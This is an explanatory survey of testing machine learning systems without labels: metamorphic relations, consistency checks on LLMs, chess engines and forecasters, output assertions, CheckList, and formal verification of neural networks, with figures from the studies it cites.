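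Xie and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the faulty programs by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. On the easiest data, the original naive Bayes program had an error rate of 0.07%. Five of the 20 faulty versions exposed by the relations had the same rate, so a developer looking only at the score would have had no reason to suspect them.

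One fault affected how the nearest-neighbour program measured distance. The program should add up the squared differences between two cases over all their features, but the altered line kept only the difference for the last feature. The error rate on the easiest data rose from 0.06% to 1.55%, which would still look excellent to anyone who hadn't seen the original figure. The relations exposed the fault clearly. One adds a feature with the same value for every case, which should not change any prediction. If that feature comes last, the faulty program calculates a distance of zero to every training example. Its predictions changed for 27% of the source inputs.

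However, a single test often misses such faults. Another faulty nearest-neighbour program had exactly the same error rates as the original on all three kinds of data. Only two of the relations exposed it, each on less than 5% of the source inputs.

### Inserted faults in image classifiers

Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, inserted faults into two image classifiers. The first recognised handwritten digits using a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes. One relation is that shuffling the pixels of every training and test image in the same way should leave the classifier's label and score for each image unchanged, even though a person can no longer read the digits.

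Dwarakanath and colleagues proved this relation. The algorithm uses the images only through a measure of similarity between pairs of them. In the simplest version, the similarity of images a and b is

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness values of pixel i. Shuffling the pixels only changes the order of the terms, so the sum stays the same. A second version of the classifier measures similarity from the differences aᵢ − bᵢ. For that version, adding a constant to every pixel must also leave the results unchanged.

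The second classifier was a ResNet, a deep neural network that sorts colour photos into ten categories. Its relations included swapping the red, green and blue channels in all the images, or rotating them all, and then retraining the network. A suitably rearranged network would perform just as well on the changed images, but training might not produce it. Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore required only that the networks' test loss, a measure of how far predictions are from the labels, be similar. They chose the tolerance by experiment, using code they assumed to be correct.

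| Classifier | Inserted faults | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, first version | 6 | 6 |
| Support vector machine, second version | 6 | 6 |
| ResNet | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 28 | 20 (71%) |

The total is somewhat inflated because it counts the same six faults twice, once for each version of the support vector machine. All six made the program read the labels from the wrong column of the data file. Counting them once gives 14 out of 22, or 64%.

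The relations missed every fault that changed the ResNet's architecture, such as one that gave it extra channels. Dwarakanath and colleagues saw no noticeable change in the outputs for these faults. A network with the wrong architecture can learn equally well from images in any colour order, so comparing its results across colour orders doesn't reveal the fault.

Retraining also made the tests expensive. One training run took about ten hours on a tenth of the data, and the whole study used 163 days of computing time. Two cheaper relations work on a network that somebody has already trained. This ResNet first subtracts an image's mean pixel value μ from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation σ. If the tester doubles every pixel value, the factor of two cancels:

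(2x − 2μ)/(2σ) = (x − μ)/σ.

The network should therefore give the same result for both images, and even a small difference reveals a fault.

Random variation complicates all these comparisons. The ResNet gave different results on a GPU even with the same data and a fixed random seed, which could have caused false alarms when checking exact relations. Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore ran everything on a CPU.

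### Early tests of driving systems

Around the same time, Tian and colleagues built DeepTest (2018), which applied metamorphic relations to self-driving car networks that choose a steering angle from a camera image. It changed the contrast of road images, blurred them, or added artificial rain or fog. The road still bends the same way after these changes, so the steering angle should stay about the same. The relation needs a tolerance because many slightly different angles are safe. They based theirs on the network's usual error and reported thousands of violations.

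Marijan and Gotlieb note that DeepTest's images were not realistic enough for testing real-world systems. If a network fails on artificial fog that no camera would record, the failure may not matter on the road. A later tool, DeepRoad, used a neural network to generate more realistic scenes in different weather.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019), Zhou and Sun tested the part of Baidu's Apollo driving system that finds obstacles from laser scans. They took 1,000 scans and added random points outside the area that mattered for driving. The system should still have detected every obstacle it had found inside that area. With 10 extra points, obstacles disappeared in 27 of the 1,000 scans, with 100 points in 121, and with 1,000 points in 335.

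Each disappearance shows that the system made a mistake, but somebody would have to examine the scene to tell whether it missed a real obstacle after the points were added or falsely detected one in the first scan. In either case, the extra points beside the road affected what the system detected on the road.

These results are old and don't show how often current driving systems fail. The basic method is still used because it needs only a way to change inputs and compare outputs. Terragni reports that Meta, NASA and Google have used metamorphic testing. He recommends rerunning a fixed set of relations whenever a model or prompt changes, to see whether the failure rate rises. Researchers also still test learning algorithms by transforming their training data. *Identifying inconsistent software defect predictions* does this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and logistic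 regression used to predict which parts of a software project contain defects.

### Where relations come from

Most metamorphic relations come from people who know the subject. A mathematician knows that sin(π − x) = sin x, and a driver knows that fog doesn't change how sharply a road bends. Writing relations takes effort, but Terragni points out that one relation can check any number of automatically generated inputs, whereas each label can check only one.

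Some relations find more faults than others. Xie and colleagues recommend relations whose source and follow-up inputs make the program take different steps. If a route-finding program searches forward from the starting point, swapping the start and the destination makes it explore the network in a different order, so a fault is less likely to affect both results equally. The swap may change little if the program searches from both ends.

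Testers must also establish that each relation is valid. The strongest support is a proof, like the one for the shuffled pixels, but a proof requires an exact definition of what the program should compute. No such definition exists for steering in fog, so the relation depends on human judgement, and people may disagree about how much the angle should be allowed to change. The tolerance for the ResNet was based on experiments with code that might itself have contained faults.

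Software can also search for relations. *GenMorph* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) does this with genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the most promising. If the search learns from the program's own behaviour, it may produce a relation that holds only because of a fault. For example, the squared-sine program always satisfies f(−x) = f(x), which is false for the sine. A tester who adopted this relation would reject a corrected program.

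Language models can propose relations from requirements, documentation or source code, and write the code that transforms the inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, which reviews 93 studies, also describes agents that generate tests, run them, check the results and refine the tests in a loop. Producing candidate relations therefore takes less work, but each one must still be confirmed by a proof or a knowledgeable person. Terragni still lists automatic discovery of relations as an open problem. A relation's validity is especially hard to establish when the program under test is a language model, because a small change in wording can change the meaning of a question.

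## Metamorphic tests on language models

A metamorphic relation links the correct outputs for related inputs, so a tester can use one to check a language model without knowing the right answer to either input. But with text, people can disagree about whether a rewording kept a question's meaning and whether two differently worded answers agree. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran a large experiment to measure how much this matters, and compared the tests' verdicts with ordinary labels.

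### The LLMorph experiment

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, kept the 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 different relations for 24 tasks. The most common kind requires the output to stay the same, for example after someone misspells a word, substitutes a synonym, or translates the text into another language and back. Others require the output to change, for example after someone adds a negation. A few require a specific change. For example, if a model labels one person in a text as another's "parent", swapping the two people should change the label to "child".

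Their tool, LLMorph, implements 36 of the relations. They used it on four tasks:

- answering a question from a passage
- natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or neither
- rating how positive or negative a text is
- relation extraction, which means naming the relationship between two things in a text

For each task, Cho and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs from a labelled dataset and used them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The experiment covered 561,267 test groups, each consisting of a source input and its follow-up. Ordinary code made the simple changes, such as typing errors, and Hermes 2 wrote the paraphrases. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that using one of the tested models to write them could have biased the results. All three models are now several generations old, so their failure rates are a poor guide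 to those of current models, but the difficulties with the relations are likely to persist.

One of the tests gave GPT-4 a premise about a man playing and the hypothesis that he was performing. GPT-4 answered "neutral", meaning that the hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it. The tool then paraphrased the text, left the instructions unchanged, and asked again. GPT-4 now answered "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis follows. Both versions should have the same answer, so at least one answer was wrong. The first was right, because the man could have been playing at home. Checking only that answer against its label would have recorded a pass and missed the error on the paraphrase.

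### How often a relation flags a wrong answer

The outputs violated the relation in 18% of groups on average, but the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The rate was near zero for one relation under which the model must not answer that A contradicts C if A implies B and B implies C. The relation that swaps two entities had the 80% rate. GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, 21%.

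Because the datasets had labels, Cho and colleagues could also check whether each source answer was right:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

These averages are rounded, so they don't add up to exactly 100%. The source answer was wrong in about 37 of every 100 groups, and the relation flagged 10 of those, or 27%. It also flagged 11 of the 64 groups with a right source answer, or 17%. One relation on its own is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular answer is right. A violation raised the probability that the source answer was wrong from 37% to only 48% (10 out of 21), and a pass lowered it to 34% (27 out of 80).

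Metamorphic tests that reword the input can miss errors because many errors survive the rewording. A model that misinterprets a passage will often misinterpret the paraphrase in the same way and give the same wrong answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* describes the same weakness in tools for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. These tools ask a question in several ways and flag disagreement between the answers, so they miss a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

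The figures also vary by task:

| Task | Relation violated | Source answer wrong | Wrong source answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 24% | about 13% |
| Natural language inference | 17% | 29% | about 21% |
| Sentiment | 25% | 18% | about 28% |
| Relation extraction | 32% | 87% | about 34% |

The 87% for relation extraction is misleading because Cho and colleagues counted many acceptable answers as wrong. Two people or things can be related in several ways, but they picked one recorded relationship at random as the label. The other three tasks are a better guide to how metamorphic relations perform, and on those tasks the relations caught a smaller share of the wrong answers. Running several relations on each input would catch more wrong answers but also raise more false alarms.

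Metamorphic tests work on inputs without labels, which is a stronger argument for them than the 11% of groups where only the relation failed. Cho and colleagues treat those groups as evidence that metamorphic tests complement labels. The tests do complement a label that someone checks against the source answer alone. But if a follow-up question should have the same answer as the source, the same label applies to both, and a developer could use it to score the second answer directly.

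### False alarms

Cho and colleagues checked how many violations were real faults by taking three at random from each combination of model, task and relation and dividing them among three of the authors, who judged about 62% to be real. (The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another.) The share among all violations could be different, because rare and common violations counted equally in the sample. The share of real faults also depends heavily on the test. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70% across relations and tasks.

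The most common cause was a transformation that changed too much or too little. Under one relation, misspelling a word should not change the answer, but the tool changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Synonyms can also change too much for some tasks. Replacing "great" with "superb" hardly affects a question about a film, but it may rightly raise the film's sentiment score.

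In other cases the tool was wrong about whether two answers meant the same thing. LLMorph uses a small language model to score their similarity, and by default counts them as equivalent at 0.8 and as different at 0.4. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the tool did not match "unknown" with another way of saying that the passage contained no answer. Natural language inference had no such errors, because the tool only had to compare three fixed labels. The thresholds can also cause the tool to miss real faults. Cho and colleagues set them so that it kept 75% of the real faults in a trial and discarded the rest.

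Some questions have more than one right answer. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I could say "son" the first time and "successor" the second. Such cases accounted for 24% of the false alarms in relation extraction.

Earlier metamorphic tests of language software had false-alarm rates between 0% and 57%, so large language models do not seem to have made false alarms more common. The problem also affects tests that use code. The survey cites a study of tools that detect defects in code, which found that many published transformations meant to preserve a program's behaviour actually changed it.

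Repeating a failed test filters out only some false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failed groups nine more times, and 28% failed in all ten runs. Among false alarms caused by a bad transformation, 46% failed every time, compared with 21% of real faults and at most 11% of false alarms caused by a bad comparison. A developer who kept only the groups that failed every time would remove most false alarms from bad comparisons, but would keep a larger share of those from bad transformations than of real faults.

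Another approach is to filter the transformed inputs before using them. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) used a second model to estimate the probability that the new text follows from the old, and vice versa. They rejected the pair if either probability was below a threshold. They checked both directions because a text that has only lost information still follows from the original. They also rejected changes that made the text much less natural. Human annotators mostly agreed that the accepted texts kept their labels. Targeting the words with the most influence on the prediction revealed 2.3 times as many verified failures as untargeted changes did.

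The systems under test were small classifiers with at most 500 million parameters. The filter can also make mistakes. One example in the paper changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The pair scored 0.65 out of 1, although many readers would say the sentence had gone from praise to criticism.

### The same document in another file format

Testers can avoid the ambiguity of paraphrase by changing only the format of an input. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) uploaded the same content to four commercial-style document workflows in four file formats, such as plain text and CSV (a simple table format). In one case, a system running on GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients needed care more urgently. Given a text file, it noted a leg fracture, found no clinical reason to prefer either patient, and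 ranked them equally. Given the same record as a CSV file, it prioritized Patient A based on the patients' jobs.

Across 48,000 runs, the decision differed between formats in 41% of cases. The evidence the system cited changed substantially in 25% of cases, and in more than a third of those the decision stayed the same, so a test of the decision alone would have missed the change. However, another metamorphic relation, which tested whether repeated runs were stable, failed in 45% of cases, so some of the differences between formats may be ordinary variation between runs.

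Terragni points out that a failed test of ordinary software leads the developer to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of learned parameters. The developer may have to change the prompt, filter the outputs or retrain the model. In this case, an easier remedy was to choose which format to send to the model, which removed up to 44% of the violations in decisions. Taking a vote over several runs helped much less.

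### Chess engines and bail decisions

For some tasks, nobody can supply a reliable label. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, studied this problem with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. People can't say what the right rating is, but they know that some positions must have the same one. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who should win. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board can't change it either.

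Rotating or mirroring 200,000 such boards changed Leela's rating of the position by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move was a blunder. Leela's playing strength, an overall score, did not reveal this mistake.

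Giving Leela eight times as much search per position cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Because such failures are rare, Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modified positions to increase the inconsistency. It found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. A low violation rate on random inputs therefore doesn't mean that severe failures are hard to find with a targeted search.

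Fluri and colleagues also tested legal decisions, where the outcome may never become known and experts may disagree. They had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants from the COMPAS data, then decide again with each defendant's criminal record made better or worse. For 78 defendants (5%), the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. They also tested a classifier that predicted whether the facts of a case showed a human rights violation. When they paraphrased the fact that the classifier weighted most, half of its "no violation" decisions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" decisions.

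The low rate of inconsistency for bail does not show that the decisions were good. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model may have applied a simple rule to the few facts it had about each defendant, and such a rule can produce consistent decisions that are legally wrong.

### Forecasts and the rules of probability

A forecast has no label until the outcome is known, but forecasts of related events must obey the rules of probability. If a model gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win and a 70% chance that someone else will, at least one forecast is wrong.

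Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on several such rules. They counted a violation as strong when it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its opposite, that means probabilities adding up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-4 gave such probabilities for 11% of pairs and GPT-3.5-turbo for 53%. A harder check used Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 strongly violated it in 59% of cases, not much better than the older model's 69%. The researchers also asked the models for quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in successive years. GPT-4 strongly violated this rule in 16% of cases.

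In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the list to ten rules and measured all violations in the same unit, the profit a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two opposing candidates a 60% chance of winning and will pay 60 cents for a ticket on either candidate. Each ticket pays one dollar if its candidate wins. A trader can sell the forecaster one ticket on each candidate for a total of $1.20 and will have to pay out at most one dollar, making a profit of at least 20 cents.

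Their actual measure uses a market with logarithmic payments. For a probability p that an event happens and q that it doesn't, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

The profit is zero when p + q = 1. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 it is about 0.01, which was the threshold for failing a check. For p = 0.89 and q = 0.01 the sum is also 0.1 away from 1, but the profit is about 0.06, because the same gap matters more near 0 or 1.

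The table shows six of the rules, with the failure rate of OpenAI's o1-mini on questions from prediction markets. The last two columns show how strongly violations correlated with forecasting error across a range of models. Forecasting error here is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

| Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation with error, market questions | Correlation with error, news questions |
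|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A and B) lies between max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) and min(P(A), P(B)) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

How badly a model broke the conditional-probability rule in the fifth row was a good guide to its forecasting error on both sets of questions. On one set, breaking the simplest rule more was associated with lower error. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few models and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. They also note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several checks, including the first two and the last in the table. That forecaster would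 fail the fifth, since 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

Training or prompting a model to pass a check may therefore not make its forecasts better. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first rule fell from 11% to 3%, but strong violations for paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the trader's profit on one rule, but this did not reliably improve the forecasts' accuracy or their results on other rules.

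### Results on newer models

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two simple consistency checks. Mutually exclusive outcomes had to have compatible probabilities, and a bitcoin price above $220,000 couldn't be more likely than one above $200,000. All the outcomes in each check belonged to a single forecasting event, which may have made consistency easier.

Models still break such rules when they answer related questions separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. They generated the opposite of each question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of increasingly general events, and found violations of all three kinds. They then compared ways to remove them:

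| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations for alternatives and opposites |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model without extra training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| A model trained to reconcile the forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

Two of the methods produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but one hardly improved accuracy and the other reduced it. A violated rule does not show which forecast to change, but the trained model could use the reasoning behind each forecast to choose. When Yuan and colleagues removed that reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

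Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven more recent models on the law of total probability, the rule in the last row of the earlier table. In one type of question, a model reads a news source's track record and estimates how likely a claim is to be true. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance if it is not. Its direct estimate for the claim should then be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

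GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's was mostly random variation, which averaging would reduce, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Models that reasoned longer were not more consistent.

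Potash generated the questions from known probabilities, so the models' answers could be compared with the correct ones. In every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the figure implied by its other answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, because two different estimates of the same probability can't both be right. A large gap is still a useful warning that needs no label, but a small gap is weaker evidence that an answer is right. On a log-odds scale, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were 0.08 from the implied figure but 0.34 from the truth. Some questions described probabilities only in words such as "usually", so a model could answer consistently using numbers that differed from the true ones.

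### Retrieval, conversations and agents

Many products combine a language model with other software, and testers can apply relations to the parts as well as to the final answer. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model. The survey describes MeTMaP, which tests the search step with groups of three sentences. The search should match sentences with similar meanings and not those with different meanings, but the databases tested often matched sentences with a similar structure instead. MetaRAG tests the answer that the model then writes. It splits the answer into single facts, rewrites each with synonyms and with antonyms, and checks both versions against the retrieved documents. If the documents support a fact, they should support the synonym version and contradict the antonym version. In another study in the survey, small changes to demographic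 details broke up to a third of the relations, so the search step can introduce bias before the model writes anything.

The right reply in a conversation depends on earlier turns, so a tool called Mortar shuffles, removes or repeats whole rounds of dialogue. Some of these changes should leave a later answer unchanged, while others remove information that the answer needs. Sensei simulates a user talking to a chatbot and checks relations across several turns.

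Agents carry out tasks by using tools, so what they did matters more than how they word the reply. Two agents could make the same flight booking and describe it differently, or give identical descriptions when only one had made the booking. ReliabilityBench therefore compares the end states, such as the bookings that exist afterwards. Another method in the survey detects inefficient plans. If an agent finds a more efficient plan after a change that should not affect the best plan, its original plan was not the best one, even if it completed the task. For teams of agents, Terragni suggests that changing the order of the calls should not alter the final answer, but this relation applies only under well-defined constraints. The order matters, for example, if one agent needs another's result.

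Agents also vary from run to run, so a single violation may be due to chance. AgentAssay, another tool in the survey, can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. The survey recommends running the same group repeatedly and testing whether violations occur more often than chance would explain, which multiplies the number of runs each test needs.

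## Written specifications and formal verification

A metamorphic test compares at least two outputs. A tester can sometimes judge one output on its own, because every correct answer must meet some condition that the tester can write down beforehand. For example, nobody may know the exact age of the person in a photograph, but an estimate of −4 years is certainly wrong. Let C(x, y) mean that y is a correct output for the input x, and let S(x, y) mean that y meets the written condition. The condition is valid if

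C(x, y) ⇒ S(x, y).

A check of a valid condition is a partial oracle, unless the implication also holds in reverse, as it does for the sorting program.

The weakest checks of this kind cover only outputs that a model has already produced, while the strongest prove that the model meets the condition for every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried.

### Assertions on outputs

Programmers often use assertions, which are statements in code that must be true whenever the program reaches them. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to learned models. Their assertions are functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and return a score. The score is zero if the function finds nothing wrong, and higher for more serious problems.

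One of them checks a model that draws boxes around cars in video. The model treats each frame as a separate photograph, so it may find a car in the first and third frames but not in the second. Real cars seldom vanish for a single frame, so the assertion reports this flicker as an error. Others follow the same pattern:

- In a self-driving car, the boxes from the laser scanner must overlap with those from the camera. If they don't, at least one of the two models is wrong.
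- In television news, a face that stays in the same place during a scene must keep the same name, gender and hair colour.
- A model that classifies heart rhythms must not switch to another rhythm and back within 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

The main part of each assertion took fewer than 25 lines of code. For each assertion, Kang and colleagues examined 50 flagged cases by hand. Depending on the assertion, 88% to 100% of these cases contained a real model error, with 96% for flicker. By the 3/n rule, even an assertion with no false alarms in 50 cases could have a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

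These percentages don't count the errors that the flicker check misses, such as when the model overlooks a car in every frame or calls a lorry a car throughout. But the check does find some errors that a developer who reviewed only low-confidence boxes would miss. In the video test, the model was more confident in some of the flagged errors than in about 94% of all its boxes.

An assertion can also suggest a correction. If the detector misses a car in one frame, the car's position in the neighbouring frames shows roughly where the box belongs. Kang and colleagues retrained the car detector on 1,000 extra frames, using such corrections in place of human labels. Its score on a standard measure of detection accuracy rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

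### Instructions that a program can check

Some requests to language models contain conditions that ordinary code can test. IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers published in 2023, has about 500 prompts with instructions such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. A short program can count the words and accept any text that is long enough, so nobody has to write a reference answer or anticipate every acceptable text.

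Such a program can still raise false alarms. If the user asks for a reply entirely in quotation marks, a model may put an introductory line before the opening mark and fail the check because of that line alone. IFEval therefore also gives a looser score, which accepts a reply if it passes with its first or last line removed. However, the looser score can accept a reply that broke the instruction. Neither version checks the content, so a nonsensical reply of 400 words still meets the length requirement.

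### CheckList

Testers can also write conditions for particular language skills. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method in which testers list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, and write up to three types of test for each.

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with a known answer. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences, all of them negative.
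- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the city in a complaint about a flight, and requires the same answer.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a message must not make its sentiment more positive.

The first type is a small specification, because one rule determines the correct label for every sentence the template can produce. The second and third types are metamorphic relations.

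Ribeiro and colleagues tested services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold for rating the sentiment of a text. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two freely available language models, after training them further on film reviews. The table gives failure rates on five of the tests:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative adjectives | 4% | 15% | 3% | 0% | 0.2% |
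| "The food is not poor." | 19% | 54% | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% | 7% |
| Changing a place name | 7% | 21% | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| Adding a negative phrase | 1% | 35% | 5% | 0% | 13% |

BERT was 92.7% accurate on the film reviews and 91.5% on those that contained a negation. But it failed on 85% of the sentences in which a negation at the end reversed the meaning. Even when a review contains the word "not", other words may reveal the writer's opinion, so accuracy on such reviews doesn't measure whether a model handles negation.

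Microsoft's team had already tested its service thoroughly, including on its own benchmark for negation. The team then found many bugs it hadn't known about in a session of about five hours with CheckList.

Templates save work, but one mistake in a template produces many wrong labels. The paper's list of examples gives "negative" as the expected answer for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." This may be a misprint, but if the test used that label, it would have marked correct answers as failures. BERT and RoBERTa failed most tests that required the answer "neutral", but their training data had only positive and negative labels.

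CheckList's failure rates date from November 2019 and don't show how current systems perform, but later researchers reused its approach. HateCheck (2021) applied minimum functionality tests to hate-speech detectors, and AdaTest (2022) had a language model propose tests for a person to select from. The metamorphic tests of large language models in the previous section extend CheckList's invariance and directional tests.

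### Bounding the outputs for a whole region

A template may produce thousands of sentences, but a mathematical proof can cover more inputs than anyone could ever run. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust around an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The condition on x′ means that no input value, such as the red value of one pixel, differs from its original by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. If each can change by at most two steps on a scale from 0 to 255, there are up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, possible images. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property for all of them at once.

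It does this by calculating limits on what the network can output. Suppose that a tiny network has one input x, which lies between −1 and 1. Two neurons calculate h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the network's score for its present class exceeds the score for the alternative by

m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The class can't change while m is positive. The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so m lies between −0.5 and 1.5. That range includes negative numbers, so the method can't rule out a change of class. In reality m never falls below 0.5, because h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, but separate ranges don't capture that.

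A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, which proves that m ≥ 0.5.

If the lines are too loose, the verifier splits the region and bounds each part separately. Splitting this example at x = 0 would make even the simple ranges work, because in each half one of the two neurons is always zero. A large network may need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. Many tools also search for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. A verifier can therefore return "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

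### Robust and wrong

Local robustness, like the metamorphic test with the darkened photo, requires only that the answers be equal, so it doesn't show that the answer at x is right. A network that answers "dog" for every image is robust around every input and for every ε.

Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. This brings back the need for labels. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks whose training was designed to make them provably robust:

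| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

In the first row, the network is right on 17.5% of images without a proof of robustness. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on only 6.6% of images, so for at least 10.9% of all images, a change too small for most people to notice turns a right answer into a wrong one. A certificate covers only images close to a labelled one, so it doesn't cover a new photo of the same object from another angle.

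### Rules for avoiding a collision

A verifier can also check rules unrelated to small changes in an image. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers about an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It then scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

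In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published ten properties for these networks together with an early verifier, Reluplex. Under one property, the network must never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead, and flying fast towards the network's own aircraft.

The rule doesn't specify which turn to make, so a network that always turned the wrong way would satisfy it. But checking it requires no labels, and it covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the region. Verifiers have proved that 42 of the 45 networks satisfy it and found counterexamples for the other three.

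The ten properties give 186 combinations of property and network, because some apply to only one network. When researchers first attempted them, a single combination could take days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination, three tools settled all 186. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

### The 2026 competition

The main track of the competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

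| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

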